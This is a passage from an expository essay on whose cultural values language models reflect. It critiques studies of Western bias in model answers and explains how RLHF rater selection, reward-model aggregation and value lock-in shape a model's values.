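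Finally, readers can easily mistake the low end of the scale for a normal or neutral position from which everyone else deviates. Atari and colleagues don't intend this, since they argue that Americans are unusual.

The human groups closest to GPT were Western, but they were not especially close, because GPT was an outlier from every human group on some of the main dimensions of variation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tested 106 models with 150,000 queries each and compared them with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values from Schwartz's theory. Most of the models were farther from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. The models also clustered tightly, and about half of a representative group of 21 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

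That last comparison is rough, because variation in one model's answers to reworded questions differs in kind from variation between people. The finding about distance is more useful. Researchers who call a model's values "American" are naming the closest group, but few Americans would recognise the whole set of answers as their own.

### An audit of advice

People ask chatbots for advice but rarely ask them to fill in questionnaires, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas. In one, which resembles the case of the woman whose parents have found her a husband, a family wants the writer to marry someone educated, respected and financially stable. The writer feels no emotional connection to this person, but the family has already begun making plans.

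The prompts came from imaginary users in ten countries. Some were in English and some in a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". This produced 840 replies. Two other AI models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a benchmark for the user's country, based on a World Values Survey question.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was about 1.8 points both for the arranged marriage and for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career. The models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark only when an employee wanted to challenge a manager. Among countries, the gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models apply Western individualism to most of the world and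 an outdated stereotype of group-minded people to Japan.

The audit's published scores make it possible to separate the advice from the benchmark. This table averages both over the ten dilemmas:

| User's country | Advice | Survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
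| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users nearly the same advice, so the difference between their gaps between advice and benchmark (+1.85 and −0.43) comes almost entirely from the benchmarks. The Japanese result is therefore poor evidence that the models stereotype Japan. Advice to Americans and Germans was also more individualist than their benchmarks, by almost as much as advice to Indians. A model that simply repeated Western values should have had a gap close to zero for those two countries.

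The benchmarks are therefore crucial, but they are weak. Each dilemma depends on a single survey question, and the question used for arranged marriage is meant to measure attitudes to divorce. A person can think divorce acceptable and still want her parents to choose her husband. On this question Nigeria scores exactly 1.00 and Japan exactly 5.00. Jeripity Venkata explains such scores as national averages at the end of the answer scale, but that would require practically everyone in a country to give the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scores so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

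The audit may have used the wrong questions. In the seventh-wave questionnaire, item 45, which the audit uses for divorce, appears to be about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Item 71, which it uses for deference to authority, appears to be about confidence in the government. If so, Japan's extreme score does not measure attitudes to marriage.

The scoring also adds uncertainty. The two AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, so a judge's assumptions about Nigeria, for example, could have influenced its score for a reply to a Nigerian. Nobody from the ten countries checked the scores.

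The advice scores are more informative than the gaps. The average was well above the neutral point of 3 for every country except India. One judge also rated support for personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 across all kinds of dilemma. The models gave somewhat more collectivist advice when a country was named, but mostly from a starting point that favours individual choice.

That starting point isn't necessarily wrong for the people who ask. Someone who tells a chatbot that she feels nothing for her suitor may want support that the average person in her country doesn't need. A survey benchmark measures what people in her country believe, but not how much weight she wants their beliefs to have.

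### How much of the measurement is noise

A person's views on abortion don't usually change because an interviewer sounds friendlier. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether language models are as steady. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), and repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated

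noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation between models

Each kind of variation is measured as a standard deviation. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.4 across repeats and 0.8 across wordings, while the average answers of different models vary by 1.0 (invented figures). The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences between models.

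The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between real countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B. Larger models were not reliably steadier, since GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model intended for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place either model on the map. Developers train models to avoid the questions that divide cultures most sharply, so better safety training may leave researchers with fewer answers to measure.

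All ten models that could be placed on the map were on its self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. This is compatible with a high ratio of noise to signal, because "signal" in the formula means variation between models, not between countries. If every model gave similar Western answers, the signal would be small and the ratio high. A model with a high ratio is hard to tell apart from other models, but its answers may still differ clearly from those of the average Pakistani.

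The study suggests that the clustering may reflect how researchers question models more than what the training data contains, because models from China did not move towards China on the map. This is possible, but the study can't establish it, because all the questions were in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers. AceGPT is also a weak test of Arabic training, since its developers built it from Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text.

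### Reversed answers and missing options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar problems in five leading models. They asked the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the options so that "not at all important" came first. This often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

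In another test, models chose between job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gave a rating changed the results substantially for some values. An employer who added "explain your answer" to a hiring prompt could therefore unintentionally change which values the system rewarded.

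Instructing models to answer as people from a particular country did not solve the problem. Even with the better of two methods, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as one country's answers were from another's. On this measure, a survey of a different country would, on average, be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as its people. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because averages over many respondents tend to be moderate, while a single model picks one option per question, but it is still a good reason not to replace surveys with simulations.

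Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns the value of human life. An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which made GPT-4o choose one side each time, had reported that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar ranking when they forced a choice, but when they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The Moral Machine had the same flaw because it also forced a choice.

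### Which part of the Western-bias claim stands

The claim holds for the models as a group. Several teams have found the same tendency in different models over three years, and assigning the models a role doesn't remove it. When Eren and colleagues told five models to answer as people in 234 occupations, the answers varied but stayed within a largely Western part of the map. Answers given as accountants shifted towards the region of East Asian countries, and those given as theologians became more traditional. The text and human raters that developers use for training are probably part of the explanation.

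When asked in English, these models tend to favour self-expression and individual choice, and their answers are closer to those of people in rich Western countries than in Ethiopia or Pakistan. There is much less evidence for other languages and for long conversations. Several of the studies rely on the same ten questions, so their results are not fully independent of one another.

More precise claims have not held up. A single test can't show that a model has Dutch values, or that one company's model is more Western than another's, because changing the tone or answer format could reverse the result. A developer who claims that a new model has moved closer to Indian values should at least show that the shift is larger than the effect of rewording the questions.

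### Less Western answers and human rights

Zhou and colleagues tested whether correcting any lean towards Western values in language models might conflict with human rights. They asked five models the World Values Survey's questions and compared the answers with those of people in each country. They then used a majority vote of three AI judges to decide whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter.

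The first column of figures in this table shows how strongly a model's answers resembled those of Western countries in particular, on a scale where 0 means no special resemblance. The other columns give the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Western resemblance | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
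| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models with less Western answers were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That is true of Qwen and BLOOM compared with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5, the most Western model, had almost exactly the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. These mixed results from five models are weak evidence of a trade-off between less Western answers and respect for human rights.

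Other differences between the models could also explain the results. BLOOM is an older model whose developers did much less to train it to avoid offensive answers. That, rather than cultural variety, may be why it agrees that a man who can't father children is not a real man. Three of the tested models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also the judges, and GPT-4 came out best.

Some of the violations are doubtful. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. The judges counted "fairly often" as a violation of political rights, although a person who gives that answer is reporting an abuse and may well be complaining about it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judgements by hand and found them 91% accurate, but the two had disagreed about cases such as not wanting a drug addict as a neighbour.

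The survey data support the worry better than the comparison of models does. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders said never, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced the survey answers from Tajikistan would often tell a woman there that a beating could be justified. It would represent her country's stated opinions accurately but fail to protect her. A national average also doesn't show what women who have been beaten would say if they could answer safely, and a developer who matches a model to that average sides with the majority against them.

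### Values in real conversations

Surveys and invented dilemmas do not show what models do in ordinary use. In 2025 Anthropic published *Values in the Wild*, a study of real conversations with its Claude models. From about 700,000 conversations in one week, the researchers kept the roughly 308,000 in which Claude had to do more than state facts. They then used Claude itself to label the values expressed in its replies, such as concern for accuracy or for a user's independence.

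The labelling produced more than 3,000 distinct values, but the most common were practical ones like helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Values also varied by subject. In relationship advice, Claude was especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". "Healthy boundaries" comes from modern therapy. The parents of the woman considering marriage might not see why they should stay out of her choice of husband, though they would probably agree about mutual respect.

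Jeripity Venkata cites the study as evidence that Claude emphasises personal autonomy. It is better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because the users had real problems and nobody was testing the model. But it didn't compare Claude's values with those of people in each user's country, so it can't show whether Claude's values were Western. It also covered only one company's users during one week, and many of them wanted help with work, which may be why professionalism ranks so high. Claude also labelled its own replies, and a model may fail to label a value that it treats as a default.

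### Centaur and the people behind its predictions

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. To build it, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments described in plain English, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The tasks include gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

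Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices it had not seen. In nearly every experiment, it predicted those choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, have questioned whether it reaches its predictions in a human way. They reported that it could recall hundreds of digits at once, while most people manage about seven.

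Which humans Centaur describes depends more on who took part in the experiments than on how the model works. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards WEIRD populations. The unseen participants came from the same experiments as those in the training data, so Centaur's success shows that it can predict more people of the same kind. The millions of choices in the dataset don't correct this bias, because each participant made nearly 180 of them on average, and more choices by the same person don't show how people in other populations would choose.

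Researchers could test the broader claim by giving Centaur the ultimatum game as fieldworkers ran it in small-scale societies. To count as a model of human behaviour in general, it would have to predict that Machiguenga villagers offer about a quarter of the money and that Gnau villagers sometimes refuse offers of more than half.

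## How training turns people's choices into a model's values

Comparing a model's answers with survey responses can show whose views the model's answers resemble, but not how the resemblance arose. Developers turn a large body of text into a chatbot in several steps, and different people influence each one. A person using the chatbot has no way of finding out who most of them were.

### The people behind each step

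The best-documented example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that directly preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how they made it from GPT-3, an earlier model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but its makers were unusually open about whose judgements they used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details about its feedback, and takes its description of the raters from the 2022 paper.

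| Step | Whose choices count | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the first round of training | People whose writing survives in digital form, including some of the dead | People who left no writing |
| Written rules | Mostly company staff | Most users |
| Comparisons of answers | Paid raters, and the customers who wrote the questions | The dead, and anyone the company didn't hire |
| Reward model, which scores answers | The same raters, merged into one | Raters who disagree with the result |
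| Tuned model | Staff who decide how strongly the scores should change it | People who would have weighed things differently |

In the first step, people's influence depends on how much they wrote and how much of it developers can obtain. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. This is also the only step that draws on people who have died, and it draws on very few of them. For example, ProgressGym's nine centuries of text come from four collections, and legal documents make up about two thirds of the text, judging by the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report. A model can learn from legal documents what courts ordered, but much less about what people who never went to court thought was fair.

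OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules for InstructGPT's raters, revised them during the project and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training data collection, but truthfulness and avoiding harm during the final evaluation. A rater could therefore rank the same two answers differently at each stage without changing her own values.

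A small instruction to raters can also give a model a noticeable habit. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A chatbot that hedges about the woman's marriage may have picked up the habit in the same way, rather than from anyone's view of marriage.

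OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the comparisons. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each set. Where it could compare contractors, they agreed about 73% of the time.

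OpenAI selected these contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, which could have excluded people with different values. A second group, who hadn't taken the selection test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which suggests that the test had little effect on that preference. But the second group came from the same two hiring firms, and most of the prompts were ordinary writing tasks, on which people from different cultures may well agree.

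The customers who wrote the prompts also mattered, because raters can only judge answers to questions someone has asked. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. If no customer asked about arranged marriage, the raters had no chance to say what a good answer would be.

The reward model then learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and scores each answer. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, and about 70% of those made by other raters. Finally, the chatbot answers thousands of prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to produce answers with higher scores.

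Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model with a particular group of people, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than with any broader idea of "human values". They didn't claim that this was the right group, and they doubted that anyone could train one system to suit everybody's preferences.

### The same behaviour fits many values

A rater's choice, a purchase and a "yes" to a suitor are all behaviour. Learning values from behaviour requires distinguishing what a person wanted from what she merely did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough on its own to make this distinction.

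They describe a person with three things. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation. Her reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what she wants. Her planner, p, is the process that turns wants into actions, with all its biases and slips. The three fit together if

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. Suppose the woman accepts the match. All of these accounts fit:

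| What she wants | How she decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A marriage that her parents approve of | She judges well | She says yes |
| To choose for herself | She gives in to pressure | She says yes |
| To avoid this man | She reliably picks whatever she wants least | She says yes |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | She says yes |

Watching her for longer wouldn't help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

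Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the absurd third account is almost as simple as a sensible one, because reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a few symbols. Some empty accounts, such as "she wants to do whatever she does, and does it", are even shorter. A realistic account is probably longer than the empty ones because it has to specify when pressure affects her and by how much.

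That last step is an argument, not a proof, and the result depends on using what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" programming language. The basic problem doesn't depend on that step or the choice of language. It is a version of David Hume's point that a description of what people do cannot, by itself, establish what they ought to do.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions because observation can't supply them. Asking the woman what she wants is a good idea, but her reply is also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that she means it and isn't just being polite. Most people would accept that assumption in most conversations, so the proof is no reason to give up on learning what people want. It does mean that every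 method for doing so includes assumptions about what counts as a mistake, whether or not its designers have written them down.

### When a wedding present counts as a mistake

Suppose a nurse uses an AI system that manages her budget by learning her preferences from her bank records. She has high-interest credit card debt. In May she spends most of a month's pay on presents for a cousin's wedding.

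If the designers assume that people in debt overspend on others because of social pressure, the system will classify the presents as a lapse and may suggest a spending limit before the next wedding. If they assume instead that adults generally meet their obligations to relatives on purpose, the system will treat the debt as the problem and the presents as a fixed cost, and will help her save for the next wedding. The bank records fit both assumptions equally well.

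Which assumption seems natural to designers depends partly on how the people around them cope with misfortune. A large present looks optional where people rely mainly on banks, insurers and pensions, but where relatives pay the school fees and hospital bills, failing to give one may be closer to letting an insurance policy lapse. The Gnau villagers who refused generous offers in the ultimatum game had a similar reason to be careful about gifts, since accepting one created a debt.

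Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that cultures differ in this way. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that American adults tended to explain other people's behaviour by their personalities, while Indian adults paid more attention to circumstances and social roles. Someone who explains behaviour by personality is more likely to conclude that the nurse is bad with money. But designers couldn't solve the problem by finding out the nurse's nationality because, as Armstrong and Mindermann also note, people within one culture disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind if the questions come in a different order.

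### Critics of reading values from choices

In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) argues that a system that registers gifts only as an exchange of objects will miss the bonds and obligations they create. More broadly, she thinks AI researchers have mistaken one culture's picture of people for human nature. In that picture, people are separate individuals who rationally maximise their own utility.

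She also draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali. Men there sometimes bet so much that, by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's reasoning, they stood to lose more happiness than they could gain, and so were being irrational. Geertz thought they were mainly using money to contest status and express loyalty. A system that learned from the bets alone would infer either that Balinese men love risk or that they can't calculate odds.

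Schmer-Galunder is right that the meaning of such choices comes from their setting, and a computer science proof by Armstrong and Mindermann supports her. But her account of the field is too sweeping. Researchers have spent years building systematic human biases into their models, and a utility function can include duties to a cousin as easily as a new car. She says anthropology offers no technical fixes, but her argument suggests a practical rule for the budgeting system's designers, which is to find out what presents are for in the nurse's community before deciding that hers were a mistake.

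Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how often researchers rely on choices in this way. They read 94 research papers on value alignment, with these results:

- 79% neither defined nor described values.
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.
- 91% didn't refer to a specific group of people whose values a system should follow.
- 53% treated values as fixed over time.

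The second figure partly reflects how the team chose the papers. The team started from four influential works on learning from human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and looked for papers that cited them. Researchers who build on a method for learning preferences naturally write about preferences. The sample also ends in 2024.

The fourth figure is also weak because two team members reading the same paper agreed only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, about whether it treated values as fixed. They agreed 80% of the time about whether a paper stated whose values it meant. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the figures in its table average about 70%. Its best-supported finding is therefore the one most relevant here, that researchers seldom say whose values they mean.

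Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which one AI model compares another's answers because human raters are slow and expensive. People still influence the result through the judging model's training and instructions. But a human rater in Manila who thinks an instruction is foolish can object in the chat room and may get it changed.

### How a reward model combines people who disagree

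Reward models have their own assumption about mistakes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games. If u(X) and u(Y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers X is

P(X over Y) = exp(u(X)) / [exp(u(X)) + exp(u(Y))]

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses answer X is one half, and it rises as X's score increases relative to the other's. The formula uses the same scores for everyone and assumes that people occasionally choose the lower-scoring answer by chance. If raters from two cultures consistently disagree, the formula treats their disagreement as random error.

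Suppose that answer X to the woman's question begins by asking what she wants, and answer Y begins by asking what her parents know about the man. One group of raters chooses X with probability 0.8 and another group chooses it with probability 0.1 (all figures in this example are invented). If the first group makes up 70% of the raters, the pooled rate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

and X wins. The reward model learns a lead for X of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36 points. With the shares reversed, the pooled rate is

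0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

and Y wins by 0.80 points. Nobody's opinion about the marriage has changed. The company has only hired different people.

X scores higher when the first group makes up more than about 57% of the raters. In a panel of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that means at least 23 people, so replacing a single contractor could change the result.

The last step of training can turn a narrow lead into near-unanimity, because it rewards the model for producing the higher-scoring answer and not for matching the raters' proportions. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If that earlier model gave X and Y equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal tuned model gives X with odds of

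(0.59 / 0.41)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the model gives X 59% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it gives X about 97% of the time, so users would see Y only about 3% of the time, even though raters preferred Y in 41% of comparisons.

Developers can reduce the problem if the reward model has information about who is asking. For example, the model can learn to score answers differently for a woman who mentions that her family has always arranged marriages, provided raters saw similar prompts and judged the answers with someone like her in mind.

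### Why the list of possible answers matters

With more than two answers, the result can be stranger. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as their culture or income, the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the alternatives.

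Suppose we add a third answer, Z, which is a refusal to give advice. In this invented example, 60% of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against the first alternative | Against the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% (Y) | 60% (Z) | 60% |
| Y | 40% (X) | 100% (Z) | 70% |
| Z | 40% (X) | 0% (Y) | 20% |

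Y gets the highest score, although most raters prefer X to Y. Without Z, X would have won. No rater prefers Z to Y, so Z affects the outcome only by being on the list. Whoever decides which answers to show raters, usually a developer using an earlier version of the model, can therefore influence the result without rating anything.

Raters who understood this could also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretended to like Z more than Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the standard method gives raters this incentive to misreport their preferences, though they don't claim that raters are doing so.

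The Borda count also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each person. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information inconveniences 80% of users by 1 point each and benefits the other 20% by 20 points each. The average net benefit is 3.2 points per user, but four out of five users prefer an answer without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

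Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always correct this, because choosing one answer over another doesn't show how strongly someone feels. They wouldn't simply give strong feelings more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The standard method does rank answers correctly by their average value if disagreement amounts to similar random noise for every answer. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, which real datasets don't have, so it describes a tendency and can't predict a particular model's answers.

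The team proposes having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that raters may be using different standards. The team tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing the model which was which. As intended, the model's estimates showed more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either part. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of test cases, down from 25% with the standard method. The raters' disagreement in this test came from different instructions rather than different cultures. The method could flag the marriage question as disputed, but developers would still have to decide whose answer to give.

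### Whom developers have asked

Before it built InstructGPT, OpenAI had recognised that it matters who the raters are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an optional survey that 21 of its raters answered. They varied in age, nationality and education but were more likely to be White and American. The paper recommends including members of the groups that a model will affect, especially for tasks where people may disagree.

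Many later researchers didn't report how many raters they had. Smart and colleagues found that the pools usually had fewer than 100 people. Their count of papers that left out the number of raters is unreliable, because they write both that 29 of the 94 papers gave it and that 77% of the papers with human raters didn't. If both were true, there would be about 126 papers with human raters.

Even a large pool of people can be unrepresentative. The largest they found was about 13,000 volunteers for a project called OpenAssistant, and nearly nine in ten of those who answered a survey about themselves were men.

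Other projects have sought a wider range of people. For PRISM, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to several models and scored the replies. The dataset has about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Participants from different backgrounds raised different subjects, and the ranking of the models depended partly on whom the researchers included. Because PRISM records who gave each score, other researchers can look for disagreements that a pooled dataset would hide. But everyone took part online and in English, so PRISM still leaves out most of the people whom earlier datasets missed.

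Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot instead of judging its answers. In their 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model on it. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias on a standard test.

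The organisers kept only statements that both of the main groups of voters supported. This protects people from rules that half the public rejects, but it also leaves out the hardest questions. For example, participants were divided over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, which is close to what the woman and her parents might disagree about. On such questions, the model's answers depend on its other training.

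Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, addresses the narrow range of answers that raters are given to choose from. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If all the answers raters see express similar values, they can't show that they would have preferred something else. The team therefore prompted a model to produce deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them in the five countries.

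This improvement matters because a rater in Delhi who sees two versions of "follow your heart" can only choose the better-written one, and a developer might take her choice as support for following one's heart. The dataset still covers only five countries, none of them in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Because a model wrote the answers, they could also leave out views that are rare in its training text.

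In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and put off or rejected other suggestions. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it may partly reflect which questions OpenAI asked. OpenAI also decided what to do with the answers, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A later section discusses whether a fair process could make the result legitimate.

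### Value lock-in

All of these projects record what people thought on particular dates. Qiu and colleagues worry that a widely used model could help keep those views in place, an effect called value lock-in. Developers train a model on a sample of people's values and release it to millions of users. The users absorb some of its views, which influence what they write and how they rate answers, and developers train the next model on the results. If people in 2026 share a moral blind spot, as slave-owning societies did, this feedback loop might make it harder for their grandchildren to notice.

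Choices collected from people years ago can still shape new models. Many of the papers that Smart and colleagues read used a set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, or adopted its three criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The raters who made those comparisons have continued to influence new models, whether or not they would choose the same way today.

Whether such models hold back changes in users' values depends on how strongly they influence users and whether they repeat the majority's view or reflect the range of opinion. Suppose 40% of people hold some moral view, the share is growing by one point a year, and a year of using a chatbot moves people's opinions 5% of the way towards its answers (these figures are again invented). A chatbot that expressed each view in proportion to its current support would not change the trend. One that always gave the majority's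 answer would reduce the minority view's share by 5% of 40, or two points a year, so the share would shrink by a point a year instead of growing. If the influence were only 1%, the reduction would be 0.4 points and the view would keep spreading.

Experiments show that AI writing assistants can influence what people write and think. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey shifted towards it. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. This is close to the feared effect, though it concerns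 style more than values, and nobody knows whether it persists when people write without help.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues analysed records of conversations with OpenAI's models and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of new versions and stayed lower. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks. People who ask for help with code, for example, express fewer moral ideas than people who want to talk.

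ProgressGym can't show whether lock-in happens, because it assumes that AI systems influence people, which a sceptic would question. It builds in this influence by training the simulated humans on the AI system's output.

There is also evidence that conversations with AI can loosen fixed beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. These were questions of fact on which the model had good evidence, and the result shows that lasting influence can change people's existing opinions. Lock-in would require the influence to favour existing views for years.

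Companies also revise their rules often, and a generation of models rarely stays in wide use for long. Anthropic's 2023 principles and its 2026 constitution, for example, are very different documents. Frequent replacement makes it unlikely that one model will fix the values of a particular year, but it is less of a safeguard if each new model learns from old comparisons, the verdicts of AI judges and text that earlier models helped to write. Developers could test for this by asking new groups of chatbot users and non-users the same moral questions every few years and checking whether the two groups' views change at different rates.

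## Defining human behaviour by a shared human nature

A company trains its models on the choices of particular people in particular years, however carefully it selects those raters. If humans shared a nature despite their different customs, developers could aim for that instead, and the choice of raters would matter much less. The lists of universals record what recent societies have in common, but a theory of human nature also has to explain why. Most current theories explain this through evolution.

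### Hull's case against a human essence

On the traditional view, humans have an essence, a set of properties that all humans and no other creatures have. Philosophers have proposed reason, language, morality, humour and the knowledge of death. In 1986 the American philosopher David Hull argued that this view is incompatible with evolutionary biology. Biologists assign an animal to a species by its ancestry, so a dog that can't bark is still a dog. Members of a species also differ from one another, and natural selection depends on those differences. All the members of a species may share a trait that no other species has, but Hull thought such cases were rare and temporary.

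He also rejected a looser version, in which a creature is human if it has enough of the traits on a list. Biologists who had tried to define species by clusters of traits found that they could divide the same organisms in indefinitely many ways.

Hull then asked why people would have to be essentially the same to have human rights. AI policy writers should ask this too. Newborns can't reason or speak, and some adults never will, so a rule that protected only beings with such essential traits would exclude them. Protecting everyone born to human parents would include them without relying on any claim about how humans behave.

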